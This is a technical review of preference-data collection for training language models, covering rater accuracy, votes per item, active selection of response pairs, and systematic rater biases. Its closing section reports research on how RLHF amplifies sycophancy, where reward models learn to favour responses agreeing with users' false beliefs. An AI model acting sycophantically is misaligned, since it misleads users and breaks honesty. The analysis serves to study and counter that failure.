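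They also give a rule for choosing between groups of raters with different prices: hire from the group with the lowest price divided by σ². By this rule, a rater who is right 90% of the time (σ² = 0.64) is worth four times the price of one who is right 70% of the time (σ² = 0.16). If the team stops asking once one answer leads by a set number of votes, the more accurate rater is worth about five times the price at an error rate of just over 1%.

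The best rater for one comparison may not be the best for another. Liu and colleagues describe an extension of the Bradley-Terry model that multiplies the score gap by a reliability factor for each rater. Doubling the factor raises the chance of a right answer from 70% to 85% when the gap is 0.85. When the gap is 3, the chance is already 95%, and when it is 0.1, doubling the factor raises the chance only from about 52% to 55%. More reliable raters therefore help most on comparisons of moderate difficulty. People are also better at some subjects than others, so newer methods choose the comparison and the rater together and let reliability vary with the type of prompt.

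AI judges are an extreme case of raters that a team knows and can reuse. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) puts the cost of a human judgement at $5 and that of an AI judgement at a cent or less, and proposes querying the judge more often about responses whose scores vary more between queries. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) extends the idea to several judges with different prices and unknown levels of noise.

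At those prices, Karger and colleagues' rule would select an AI judge that is right 52% of the time over a human who is right 90% of the time, because the rule assumes that each vote's error is independent. But one AI judge asked hundreds of times may repeat the same mistake, so a team cannot use the rule to decide how many times to query that judge.

### More votes or more comparisons

So far the number of comparisons has been fixed. A team that can add comparisons has to decide whether to collect the next vote on an existing comparison or a new one.

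A calculation suggests that, for testing which of two models is better, labelling new items is more useful than collecting more votes on the same items. Suppose the test measures how often each model's choices match the raters' majority verdict, and let P be the chance that a majority of K votes is right. Errors in the verdicts shrink the measured gap between the models to 2P − 1 times its true size. With a fixed number of answers, more votes per item mean fewer items, so the sampling error grows in proportion to √K. The strength of the evidence is therefore proportional to (2P − 1)/√K. For raters who are right 70% of the time, this ratio is 0.40 with one vote per item, 0.33 with three and 0.30 with five.

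One vote per item is therefore the best choice for deciding which model wins, even though it makes the margin look smaller. This qualifies the lesson from Meta's chat characters, where single-vote tests hid most of the improvement. To measure the size of an improvement, a team needs less noisy verdicts or a correction for the noise. New items may also cost money to prepare. If preparing one costs about as much as a vote, three votes per item are as good as one.

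Simulation results are largely consistent with this. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) fitted a simulator to five sets of labels on subjects such as toxicity and chatbot safety. For each set, they looked for the smallest number of answers that could reliably distinguish a model from a deliberately worse version. When they measured agreement with the majority label, one or two votes per item worked best on four of the five sets, with total budgets of 250 to 2,500 answers. The fifth set had twelve categories and needed 100 votes per item.

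When they instead measured how closely a model matched the full spread of raters' opinions, the best designs used between 40 and 240 votes per item, with 1,000 answers or fewer in total. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for Google Research, Korn and Welty (2026) argue that the usual one to five raters are often too few and that reliable results often need more than ten. That advice applies to tests of the spread of opinion, since their own results favour more items over more raters per item when the measure is agreement with the majority.

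Pandita and colleagues did not check their recommendations against newly collected data, and they tried only one model of noise. Such figures are sensitive to simulation design. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), resampling the data differently raised the budget needed to compare accuracy from 500 answers to 2,500.

Extra labels on the same item can quickly lose value. Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, used three collections of dialogue in which several people had labelled the emotion in each line. They predicted one person's label from the others' and measured how much each additional label improved the prediction. The second label improved it only 32% to 38% as much as the first. They also tested rules for choosing which lines should get extra labels to help predict the labels on the next line.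 These rules worked better than spreading labels evenly on two of the collections, where features of the dialogue predicted which labels would be useful, but not on the third.

Two votes can be a good compromise when the team wants a usable verdict on each item. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes a crowdsourced test of written explanations of what single neurons in an image model respond to. Two raters per image gave the lowest expected error for most budgets, but one rater was best when another model supplied a reasonable first guess.

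For training data, the evidence mostly favours new examples. *All You Need to Know About Training Image Retrieval Models* (2025) found that covering more image classes mattered more than correcting every label, and advised teams to label more data. According to *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), Dorner and Hardt reached a similar conclusion for large budgets, under particular assumptions about binary comparisons. Meta's results with single-vote training also fit this pattern.

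There are theoretical exceptions. *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning* (2025) proves that for some models and training objectives, no amount of singly labelled data leads to the best predictions, whereas combining several labels per example does. This happens because a training objective can differ from the error the team wants to reduce, and with single labels that difference can remain however much data the team collects. Bertram and colleagues' experiments with handwritten digits also favoured several labels per example when the labels were very noisy. A team can test this cheaply before committing its budget by collecting three votes on each of a few thousand pairs, then comparing a model trained on a third of the pairs with all three votes against one trained on all the pairs with one vote each.

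## Choosing which responses to compare when training a model

When collecting training data, the budget is usually better spent on new comparisons than on extra votes on old ones, but no team can afford to label every possible pair. Sixteen responses to one prompt make 120 pairs, so 200,000 such prompts make 24 million. A fixed design can draw pairs at random or follow a rule that needs no answers, such as always pairing a small model's response with a large model's. An adaptive design trains a reward model on the answers so far and uses its predictions to choose the next pairs. Four studies from 2026 reach different conclusions about whether this helps, and those that support it differ on whether to choose near ties or pairs with large differences in quality.

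### The main selection rules

Suppose a reward model has scored several responses to a prompt, and the team has a margin of error for the score gap in each pair. The third column below shows the chance that a rater picks the response with the higher estimated score, calculated from the range of possible gaps using the Bradley-Terry model.

| Estimated gap | Margin of error | Chance that a rater agrees | Rule that selects this pair |
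|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 43–62% | Nearest tie |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 33–85% | Greatest uncertainty about the rater's choice |
| 2.2 | 1.6 | 65–98% | Greatest uncertainty about the score gap |
| 4.0 | 0.9 | 96–99% | Largest predicted gap |

Random selection gives all four pairs the same chance. It takes almost no computing and covers a wide variety of prompts and responses.

The argument for comparing near ties is that a predictable answer reveals little. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information that one answer gives about the score gap is p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the rater chooses the first response. This is 0.25 for an exact tie and about 0.045 for a gap of 3, so an answer about a tied pair gives more than five times as much information.

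However, a reward model may predict 50% either because it has good evidence that the responses are equally good, in which case the rater's choice is close to a coin toss, or because it has too little evidence to tell which is better. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, suggest that choosing the pairs with predictions closest to 50% favours the first kind, where human answers are noisiest, whereas uncertainty rules are meant to find the second.

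The two uncertainty rules in the table differ because a large margin of error does not always leave the verdict in doubt. In the third pair, the model could be badly wrong about the size of the gap and still be right about which response is better.

Pairs with the largest gap can be good training examples for DPO, because when one response is plainly better, the label is rarely wrong and the contrast is clear. With a gap of 4, though, the rater's answer conveys only about 0.13 bits, compared with one bit for an exact tie.

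### Estimating uncertainty with an ensemble

An ordinary reward model produces a single score with no margin of error. The usual way to estimate a margin of error is to train an ensemble, a group of predictors that start from different random weights, and measure how much their predictions differ. If four predictors put the chance of a rater choosing response A at 48%, 50%, 50% and 52%, the standard deviation is about 1 percentage point, and all four predict a close comparison. If the predictions are 15%, 30%, 85% and 90%, the average is still near 50%, but the standard deviation is about 33 percentage points, and the raters' answers so far do not settle which response is better.

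Training 100 separate language models would cost too much, so all the predictors in the DeepMind system built by Asghari and colleagues share one large model. The shared model turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers, and each predictor turns that list into a score by adding the outputs of two small networks. One network has fixed random weights, and the other is trained on raters' choices. The predictors tend to agree on familiar responses, because the trained network can learn to offset the random one, and they differ on unfamiliar responses, where it hasn't learned to do this. Together, the small networks add less than 5% to the number of parameters.

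Disagreement within an ensemble is useful only if it is greatest where the reward model is most wrong. Gleave and Irving tested this on summaries, using an ensemble of reward models that all began as copies of one language model. They replaced the human labels with choices from another model so they knew the true probability of each choice. The rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its error was at most 0.36. Gleave and Irving suspect the members were too similar because they started from the same model.

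Collecting answers in batches can also make some of them redundant. If the reward model does badly on one type of prompt, the 64 most uncertain pairs may all be of that type, when a few answers might have been enough to correct it. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) addresses this by favouring a varied set of prompts as well as uncertain pairs. Random selection provides variety without this adjustment.

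### Updating the model or selecting the pairs

Asghari and colleagues compared the offline, periodic and online methods with one guided by uncertainty. The first three choose pairs at random and differ mainly in how often they update the model that writes the responses. The uncertainty-guided method updates as often as the online one, but sends the rater the pair on which the ensemble disagrees most about the rater's choice.

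The online method also changes the training. The main model learns from the responses that the reward model scores highest and lowest, which requires no extra answers from raters. The team adds a small positive constant, an "affirmative nudge", to each training signal. Without this constant, performance improved for a while and then fell sharply.

All three alternatives did much better than offline training. The uncertainty-guided method did best, needing fewer than 20,000 choices to match offline training on 200,000. The paper gives no numerical saving for the other two, so this tenfold saving does not show how much selection contributed. Selection's contribution is best measured by comparing the uncertainty-guided method with the online one, because both generate sixteen fresh responses to each prompt and train on them in nearly the same way. Asghari and colleagues' plot shows a clear further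 gain from the uncertainty-guided method, and they describe the contributions of online learning and uncertainty-guided selection as "enormous".

The paper's 1,000-fold saving is an extrapolation. The team fitted the curve

w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b)

to the win rate w after n choices, with separate values of a and b for the offline and uncertainty-guided methods. According to the fitted curves, one million choices with guidance would be as good as one billion offline. The training set had only 200,000 prompts, with one choice for each, so the offline curve runs 5,000 times beyond its data.

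A small error in the exponent b greatly changes the estimated saving over that distance. For the saving to grow from 10 times at 20,000 choices to 1,000 times at one million, b must be about 2.2 times as large for the guided method as for the offline one. If the ratio were 1.9, the saving at one million would be about 340 times.

The choices came from a simulator, a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. For each pair, the experiment turned the simulator's two scores into a probability and used it to draw a choice at random. The same simulator then judged the trained models on 1,000 new prompts. All the labelling errors were therefore random, and the final test used the same preferences the models had learned from. A team working with human raters can't count on the errors being random or on the preferences being the same in training and testing.

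Oh and colleagues trained four models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters with an online version of DPO, using labels from three reward models and three versions of GPT-5. They compared choosing pairs at random with choosing them by their gap-seeking rule, using fresh responses for both.

Random pairs gave a higher average win rate than active selection in 17 of the 27 combinations of model, task and labeller. With GPT-5 as the labeller and judge, the 7-billion-parameter model beat its starting version 54.7% of the time after training on random pairs and 49.0% after active selection. Each average comes from only three runs, so many of the smaller differences could be noise.

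The active rule looked best where training was unstable. When Gemma-2B was trained on harmlessness with the Beaver safety reward model, random pairs lowered its average accuracy on standard benchmarks by 9.6 percentage points, while active selection left it almost unchanged. Oh and colleagues suggest that the rule may prevent occasional collapses, but their other results do not consistently support this. For example, on general instructions with a different reward model, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points on average with active selection and gained 1.1 with random pairs.

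The way this rule estimates gaps may explain part of its weak performance. DPO has no separate reward model, so the rule uses an implicit reward, which depends on how much more likely a response has become since training began. At the start, every response therefore has an implicit reward of zero, and the rule cannot rank the pairs. *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024), which introduced this approach, also notes that the initial model has no information about the labeller's preferences. With GPT-4 supplying the labels, the paper reported average win-rate gains of 1% to 6% over random selection and another rule.

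The DeepMind system had a separate reward model and used an ensemble to measure that model's uncertainty. When Asghari and colleagues tried online training without a reward model, it improved somewhat on offline training, but much less than online training with one did. The null result from Oh and colleagues may therefore not apply to rules that use a separate reward model.

### Large gaps as training examples

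*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) varied the selection rule while holding the source of responses constant. For each prompt, 30 open-weight models from 12 families each wrote a response, giving 435 possible pairs. After each rule had chosen its pairs, an AI judge scored both responses in each pair for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following. The response with the higher average score became the preferred one.

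The team then used each set of pairs to train an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and tested it on four benchmarks. It also used each set to train a separate reward model, which it tested on a fifth benchmark. The table shows the improvement over the starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Selection rule | Responses judged per prompt | Trained model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
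| InfoMax: greatest uncertainty about the choice | 2 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| DTS: two likely winners | 2 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB: a likely winner and its closest rival | 2 | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| DRTS: a likely winner and a likely loser | 2 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB: largest plausible gap | 2 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| MaxMin: best and worst after judging all 30 | 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| DeltaQwen: a large model's response over a small one's | 0 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

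Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 for the trained model and 0.02 for the reward model as too small to be meaningful.

InfoMax, DTS and MaxMinLCB come from research on dueling bandits, a problem in which a learner repeatedly picks two options to compare. DTS and MaxMinLCB aim to find good options without wasting many comparisons on poor ones. They found strong responses but often paired them with each other, and pairs with such small differences made poor training examples. Models trained on pairs chosen by any of the three rules did worse than models trained on random pairs.

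DRTS and DeltaUCB, the two rules Melikidze and colleagues introduced, are designed to choose pairs with a large gap in score instead. DRTS draws a plausible score for every response from the range that the ensemble allows and picks the response with the highest score. It then draws new scores and picks the response with the lowest. DeltaUCB picks the pair whose gap would be largest if the first response's score were at the top of its margin of error and the second's were at the bottom. With either rule, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs produced a better model than 60,000 random pairs.

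DRTS's advantage over random pairs varied widely between benchmarks. More than half of the average advantage came from AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares open-ended answers, and about a quarter came from a test of truthfulness. The advantage on school mathematics was 0.031.

DeltaQwen always marks the response of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters as preferred to that of one with 0.6 billion, so it needs neither labels nor a reward model. It produced a slightly better trained model than either adaptive rule did. Much of the benefit in this experiment therefore came from large gaps between the paired responses, which a team can arrange in advance, without adapting, if it knows which models are stronger.

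DeltaQwen did much worse than random pairs for the reward model, and its advantage disappeared when the team replaced DPO with either of two similar training methods. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety, since every pair comes from the same two models. Always pairing a strong model with a weak one also trains a model to copy the strong model's habits, whether or not raters would like them. Adaptive rules are more useful when nobody knows which responses the intended users will prefer.

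### Near ties that are still unresolved

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, instead want a reward model that predicts the right verdict on every pair in a collection. A pair needs no more answers once its range of possible gaps lies entirely above or below zero, because the verdict is then clear. Their simpler rule therefore scores each pair by its margin of error minus the size of its estimated gap, and sends raters the pair with the highest score. In the table of four pairs above, the scores are 0.3, 0.7, −0.6 and −3.1, so the rule picks the second pair. It would skip a tie that earlier answers had already measured precisely if another pair remained more doubtful.

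In Zhao and Jun's analysis, the saving comes from no longer asking about easy pairs once they are settled. Suppose there are 20 unrelated pairs, 19 with a gap of 1 and one with a gap of 0.1. The number of answers needed to settle a pair is roughly proportional to one over the gap squared, so in relative terms each easy pair needs 1 and the hard pair needs 100. A rule designed only to reduce the largest margin of error spreads answers almost evenly, so every pair gets about as many as the hard one needs, for a total of about 20 × 100 = 2,000. With Zhao and Jun's rule, the total is about 19 + 100 = 119. The formulas omit constants and logarithms, so the actual ratio would differ.

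Zhao and Jun tested their rule on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset, which records human choices between pairs of responses. The reward model used a frozen language model to represent each response and learned only a final scoring layer. Each rule requested 50 labels at a time, and the results are averages over 50 runs. Zhao and Jun's rule predicted held-out choices more accurately than random selection and four other methods. Choosing the pairs that seemed closest to a tie did poorly at first, because early estimates of closeness were unreliable, but almost caught up later. A rule that reduced overall uncertainty without using the answers improved quickly at first and then slowed.

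On an artificial dataset, a pure near-tie rule left far more verdicts uncertain than any other method, including random selection. Of the 100 pairs in the dataset, 40 were close, and the two items differed in almost the same way in all 40. Under the near-tie rule, most of the answers went to those pairs and revealed little about the other 60.

Aiming to get every verdict right gives a near tie the same weight as a pair with an obvious winner, which suits a test set better than training data. Zhao and Jun partly address this by using each reward model to pick the best of eight new responses. Two larger reward models on average rated the new rule's picks above those of all five alternatives, although some differences were within the margin of error. Zhao and Jun acknowledge that it is still an open question how such a reward model affects a language model trained with it.

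The case for near ties is stronger when a team only wants to score a fixed set of responses. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated raters comparing 100 items. Their best method works in rounds, like a chess tournament in which players meet opponents with similar results. It chooses pairs that make p(1 − p) as large as possible. This method needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while random pairing needed more than 17,500 to produce more accurate scores than it did. The method had enough comparisons per item to estimate each item's score and find others with similar scores. A typical training set has only one comparison per prompt, so a reward model has to estimate how close two responses are from what it has learned on other prompts.

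### Why the four studies disagree

The studies differ in several ways that affect how much a selection rule can achieve.

| Study | What adapts | Main baseline | Responses available | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asghari and colleagues | Model updates and pairs | Random pairs from the starting model | 16 from the current model | Simulator trained on human choices |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Pairs | Random pairs from the same pool | One from each of 30 models | AI judge |
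| Oh and colleagues | Prompts and pairs | Random pairs from the current model | Several from the current model | Reward models and GPT-5 |
| Zhao and Jun | Which existing pairs get labels | Random pairs and four other rules | Two recorded responses per prompt | Recorded human choices |

Differences between response pools probably explain much of the conflict over large gaps. If quality in a pool is normally distributed, two random responses differ by about 1.1 standard deviations on average, and the best and worst of 30 differ by about 4.1. A pool that mixes weak and strong models has a large standard deviation, so a gap-seeking rule can find pairs with a very clear winner. Responses from a single model are usually more alike, so even the best and worst may be fairly close. This could be why gap-seeking helped Melikidze and colleagues much more than Oh and colleagues, although their rules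 also estimated gaps differently.

The goal explains some of the remaining differences, because pairs that are good for measuring preferences need not be good examples for DPO. InfoMax, for example, did about as well as random selection for the reward model but worse for the trained model. The goal doesn't explain why DeltaUCB did best for the reward model as well. That is possibly because DeltaUCB favours pairs with uncertain scores as well as large estimated gaps, so it also explores responses that the reward model cannot yet score reliably.

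The DeepMind result fits this pattern less well, because choosing the most uncertain pair improved a trained model there, while the similar InfoMax rule did worse than random in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, the model trained directly on the selected pairs. The DeepMind system used them mainly to improve a reward model, which then chose high-scoring and low-scoring responses for the main model to learn from. Raters could therefore answer informative questions while the main model still trained on pairs with large gaps in score. A team that uses DPO alone needs the same pair to be informative and to have a large gap.

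Theory also suggests that uncertainty is useful only when it concerns a choice the main model has to make. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, give an example with one good response and two equally bad ones. Some algorithms encourage the model to produce responses whose quality relative to a reference is uncertain. If the good response is the reference, the model keeps producing the two bad ones, and raters compare those with each other, which gives no information about how either compares with the good response. Li and Yan prove that, with a probability of at least 16%, this can continue for a number of comparisons that grows exponentially with the range of rewards.

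Comparing every new response with one from a fixed, weak model does not solve this, because the new response almost always wins and the answers do not help distinguish good responses from slightly better ones. Li and Yan propose comparing a response from the current version of the model with one from the previous version, which keeps the competing response reasonably strong as training proceeds.

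### Results with human answers

Three of the four studies used automated labels, so they show how selection works when the labeller is consistent or makes only random errors. The evidence from human answers is more mixed. It comes from existing datasets, where the experimenters hide the recorded choices and reveal one whenever a rule selects that comparison.

Gleave and Irving tested rules for choosing comparisons on a set of 92,858 human comparisons of summaries. At each step they drew 16 comparisons at random and used a rule to choose one, up to a total of 4,096. They tried choosing the pair closest to a tie, choosing the pair on which an ensemble of models disagreed most, and Thompson sampling, which picks one ensemble member at random and uses its highest score to make the choice. None was significantly better than random selection. They note that this kind of test may underestimate the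 benefit of active selection, because it is limited to pairs that people have already compared and cannot include new, more informative ones.

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, directly compared simulated and human labels, though for simulated control tasks instead of language. They tested five ways of estimating uncertainty on 12 tasks. When a simulated rater always preferred the behaviour with the higher true reward, choosing comparisons to maximise the expected information from each answer beat random selection with all five estimates. This advantage disappeared for all five when crowdsourced human choices replaced the simulated labels. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the human raters had conflicting preferences that a single reward model could not capture. The reward models also fitted the human choices poorly under every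 method, including random selection, and a poor fit would make any difference between selection rules harder to detect.

The choice of selection rule mattered even with perfect labels. When Zhou and Biyik selected pairs by ensemble disagreement or closeness to a tie, their two best estimation methods no longer did better than with random selection.

Zhao and Jun's positive result is the exception among these replays. They trained only the final layer of their reward model, which made it simpler than Gleave and Irving's and let them calculate margins of error from a formula instead of relying on an ensemble of similar models. Their rule could also search the whole collection, not just 16 random pairs at a time. The advantage of using a formula may not extend to larger reward models. Liu and colleagues note that researchers have not fully studied how accurate such formulas are when the reward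 model is a deep network.

None of these replays involved people answering questions while a rule chose the next ones, so they could not test whether raters become slower or less careful when a rule keeps sending them difficult pairs. A small bias, such as a liking for longer responses, can also most easily decide the answer when two responses are nearly tied. A team considering active selection could therefore test it by randomly assigning half of its first few thousand answers to random pairs and half to selected pairs, with all responses coming from the same model.

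### The computing cost of selection

Selecting which responses to compare requires generating more responses than raters will see. The DeepMind system generates sixteen responses per prompt and selects two, and *ActiveUltraFeedback* runs 30 models. Melikidze and colleagues acknowledge that their *ActiveUltraFeedback* method reduces labelling but not computation, and suggest choosing which models to run before generating any responses.

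Oh and colleagues found that, on an Nvidia H200 processor, one cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model took 8.95 seconds with random pairs and 180.93 seconds with active selection, or 20.2 times as long. Most of the extra time went to generating candidates and scoring them.

Whether this overhead matters depends on the price of a label. If the processor costs $4 an hour, the extra 172 seconds cost about 19 cents. Suppose each cycle uses 64 labels. At 40 cents per human answer, the labels cost $25.60, and active selection pays for itself if it reduces the number of cycles by 1%. At one cent per AI judgement, the labels cost 64 cents, and the reduction has to be about 23%. The twentyfold overhead is therefore a serious objection when AI judges supply the labels, as in that study, but a minor one when people do.

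## Working out what systematic errors do to each design

When people supply the labels, errors that raters share can be a far bigger problem than the computation needed to choose comparisons. Extra votes do not remove such errors, and asking questions in a better order may not either. Adaptive questioning can still reduce the number of answers needed, but in some cases this only produces the wrong verdict sooner.

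### Truths that no questions can separate

Two different situations can lead a rater to choose response A over response B about 60% of the time. In the first, A is better by 0.4 on the Bradley-Terry scale and raters judge without bias. In the second, B is better by 0.4, but A is longer and every rater unknowingly adds 0.8 to the longer response's score.

No design can tell these apart by asking about the pair. The first answer has the same probabilities under either truth. Each later question depends only on the answers so far, so the probabilities of the questions and their answers also stay the same. Every possible record of questions and answers then has the same probability under both truths. A rule that picks A 80% of the time is right 80% of the time under the first truth and 20% under the second. Averaged over the two, any rule is right exactly half the time, whatever the budget or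 the number of rounds.

Random errors don't create this problem. If raters are right only 51% of the time, A's expected share of the votes is 51% when A is the right answer and 49% when B is, so enough votes will show which is right.

Comparing A and B with other responses doesn't help if the bias works the same way there. The answers reveal differences between total scores, and each total is the sum of a response's quality and its bonus for length. Any other division of the totals into quality and bonus would fit the answers equally well. The team needs outside information, such as the verdict of someone who ignores length. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, cite a related 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a learner cannot recover both a person's preferences and the way that person's behaviour departs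 from them by looking for the simplest joint explanation of the behaviour.

Khetan and Oh avoid the problem by defining the true label as the majority view. If 60% of a pool would choose a padded answer, that answer counts as correct, and their theorem describes how quickly each design finds it. The large advantage they report for adaptive questioning is therefore in finding the pool's majority opinion.

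Weighting raters by their agreement with others can make a shared mistake worse. Suppose four raters give the same answers on 20 comparisons, 15 of them right and five wrong. In the first pass of Karger and colleagues' algorithm, a fifth rater who makes the same five mistakes gets a weight of 20 × 4 = 80. A fifth rater who answers all 20 correctly gets (15 − 5) × 4 = 40, so the more accurate rater counts half as much.

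### When repetition repeats the error

Some systematic errors affect only one comparison. For example, an ambiguous prompt may lead every rater to misread the same two responses in the same way. If repeated votes on a comparison always agree, a rule that stops at a lead of four will always stop at 4–0, which looks like strong evidence but is only as reliable as a single vote.

Braverman and Mossel (2007), in *Noisy sorting without resampling*, worked out how much of a ranking can be recovered despite such errors. They assume that each pair has one permanent answer, which is right with a probability somewhat above one half, and that errors on different pairs are independent. Under these assumptions, the exact order can't be reliably recovered. Two neighbours in the true ranking compare in the same way with every other response, so only their direct comparison shows which is better, and that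 answer may be wrong.

The effect is large even for a short list. Suppose a team is ranking 16 responses and each comparison is right 80% of the time. Even if the team already knew which two responses fill the top two places, which two fill the next two, and so on, it would still have to order each of the eight pairs from a single answer. It would get all eight right with probability 0.8⁸, or about 17%. Without that knowledge, no method can recover the full ranking with a higher probability, even with answers for all 120 comparisons.

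An approximate order is still possible. Braverman and Mossel choose the ranking that contradicts the fewest answers. A ranking that differs from the true one on d pairs can fit the answers at least as well only if half or more of those d answers are wrong. When each answer is right with probability 1/2 + γ, the chance of this is at most e^(−2dγ²), so rankings far from the true one are almost never chosen. With high probability, the distances of the n responses from their true positions add up to a number proportional to n, and no response is off by more than a constant times log n places.

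Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues (2018) reach the same accuracy in time proportional to n log n when fewer than one answer in 16 is wrong (*Optimal Sorting with Persistent Comparison Errors*). No method can improve on that accuracy by more than a constant factor. Their search resembles Feige and colleagues' backtracking search, but it cannot confirm a position by repeating a comparison. Instead, each time it returns to an interval, it compares the new response with references slightly further out. A team that suspects persistent errors can similarly compare a response with several others of similar quality instead of buying more votes on one pair.

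Adaptive questioning keeps its advantage in choosing which pairs to compare. Mao, Weed and Rigollet (2017), in *Minimax Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Noisy Sorting*, note that the number of comparisons needed is proportional to n log n for an algorithm that chooses its pairs, and to n² for one that has to take random pairs. They also show that if a team compares only a random quarter of all pairs, the lowest achievable number of wrongly ordered pairs is about four times as large as when it compares every pair.

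These results assume that errors are independent between pairs, though Braverman and Mossel say that their proofs also work if every answer keeps the same minimum chance of being right whatever the other answers are. A preference for longer responses breaks this weaker condition too. Once a padded response has wrongly beaten three better ones, it will probably beat a fourth, so the ranking that contradicts the fewest answers will place it too high.

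### When votes are correlated

Usually, repeated votes are neither identical nor independent. Raters who read the same guidelines and notice the same surface features will tend to make mistakes on the same comparisons. If ρ is the correlation between two votes on one comparison, the average of n votes varies as much as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. Nineteen votes with a correlation of 0.2 are therefore worth 19/4.6, or about four. As n grows, the figure approaches 1/ρ, so no number of votes is worth more than five.

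In a simple pool with nearly this correlation, raters are right 80% of the time on four fifths of the comparisons and 30% of the time on the rest. Their average accuracy is 70% and the correlation is 0.19. The table compares this pool with one in which raters are right 70% of the time on every comparison.

| Rule | Error, 70% on every comparison | Error, mixed pool |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of 5 | 16.3% | 21.4% |
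| Majority of 9 | 9.9% | 19.6% |
| Majority of 19 | 3.3% | 19.5% |
| Lead of four | 3.3% (9.3 votes on average) | 19.7% (7.2 votes on average) |

In the mixed pool, a majority of 19 votes is about as accurate as four independent votes should be, with an error between those for three and five. The last ten votes barely reduce the error. Stopping at a lead of four still uses far fewer votes than a fixed 19, but a fixed seven would have an error of 20.1%, so the adaptive rule has lost nearly all of its real advantage.

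Correlation also makes raters look more accurate than they are. In the mixed pool, two votes agree 66% of the time, compared with 58% for independent votes at the same average accuracy. A team that assumed independence and estimated accuracy from how often the first two votes agree would infer about 78% and expect an error of about 0.6% from the lead-of-four rule. The actual error is more than 30 times as high.

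### When most raters are wrong

On a comparison that most raters get wrong, extra votes make the result less accurate. If each rater has a 30% chance of choosing the better response, a single vote is wrong 70% of the time, a majority of five is wrong 84% of the time, and a majority of nineteen is wrong 97% of the time. The lead-of-four rule is also wrong 97% of the time, and it takes an average of 9.3 votes, the same as when raters are right 70% of the time.

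The number of votes is the same because the rule does not depend on which response is better. Swapping the names of the two responses turns 30% accuracy into 70% without changing how long the voting lasts. A team therefore sees the same mixture of quick and slow verdicts in both cases. At 30% accuracy, about 24% of comparisons end in a 4–0 vote for the worse response, and fewer than 1% end in a 4–0 vote for the better one.

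Comparisons that most raters get wrong also affect the earlier example with 1,000 comparisons and 5,000 answers. Suppose raters are right 40% of the time, instead of 60%, on 50 of the 100 hard comparisons. The two-round design still collects three votes on each comparison, and six more if those three disagree.

| Comparisons | Raters' accuracy | Wrong with five votes each | Wrong with two rounds |
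|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 90% | 7.7 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 60% | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| 50 | 40% | 34.1 | 36.4 |
| All 1,000 | | 57.7 | 51.6 |

The two-round design still makes fewer mistakes overall, but its lead falls from about ten to six, all of it from the easy comparisons. On the 100 hard comparisons, both designs now make 50 mistakes, because the extra votes correct about two verdicts where most raters are right and spoil about two where most are wrong. If raters were 40% accurate on all 100 hard comparisons, the two-round design would make about 74 mistakes in total and the other design about 76.

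The comparisons that the two-round design cannot fix are also overrepresented in its second round. The 50 majority-wrong comparisons are 5% of the total but about 11% of those that go to the second round.

Stricter stopping rules waste more answers on comparisons where the majority of raters is wrong. In the earlier example, stopping each comparison at a lead of twelve took about 19,400 answers and left less than one wrong verdict. If the majority is wrong on 50 of the comparisons, the same rule takes just as many answers but leaves about 50 wrong verdicts. Nearly 3,000 of those answers go to confirming the majority's mistakes.

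### What a reward model learns from a shared bias

A reward model pools many comparisons, which averages out random errors but also lets it pick up a very small bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) gives an example in which raters' state while they work moves the chance of choosing one response from 50% to 53%, which adds 0.12 to the score gap in a Bradley-Terry model. On a single pair, a team would need more than 1,000 votes to distinguish this shift from chance with reasonable confidence. But if the same shift affects 10,000 comparisons that share some feature, such as a warmer tone, it is about six times the sampling error, and the reward model can learn to reward that feature.

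Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, follow this process from raters to the trained model. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief. For each prompt, they take pairs of responses, one agreeing with the user and one correcting the mistake, and average the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing one. When a Bradley-Terry model can fit the raters' preferences exactly, it gives agreeing responses a higher average reward if and only if this average is above zero. Their analysis assumes unlimited comparison data, so the bias does not come from having too few labels.

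The average depends on how strongly raters prefer each response as well as how often. Suppose raters choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine pairs and 1% of the time in a tenth, where the agreement is absurd. The log-odds are about 0.41 in each of the first nine pairs and −4.6 in the tenth, so the average is slightly below zero. A majority vote on each pair would give agreement nine wins out of ten.

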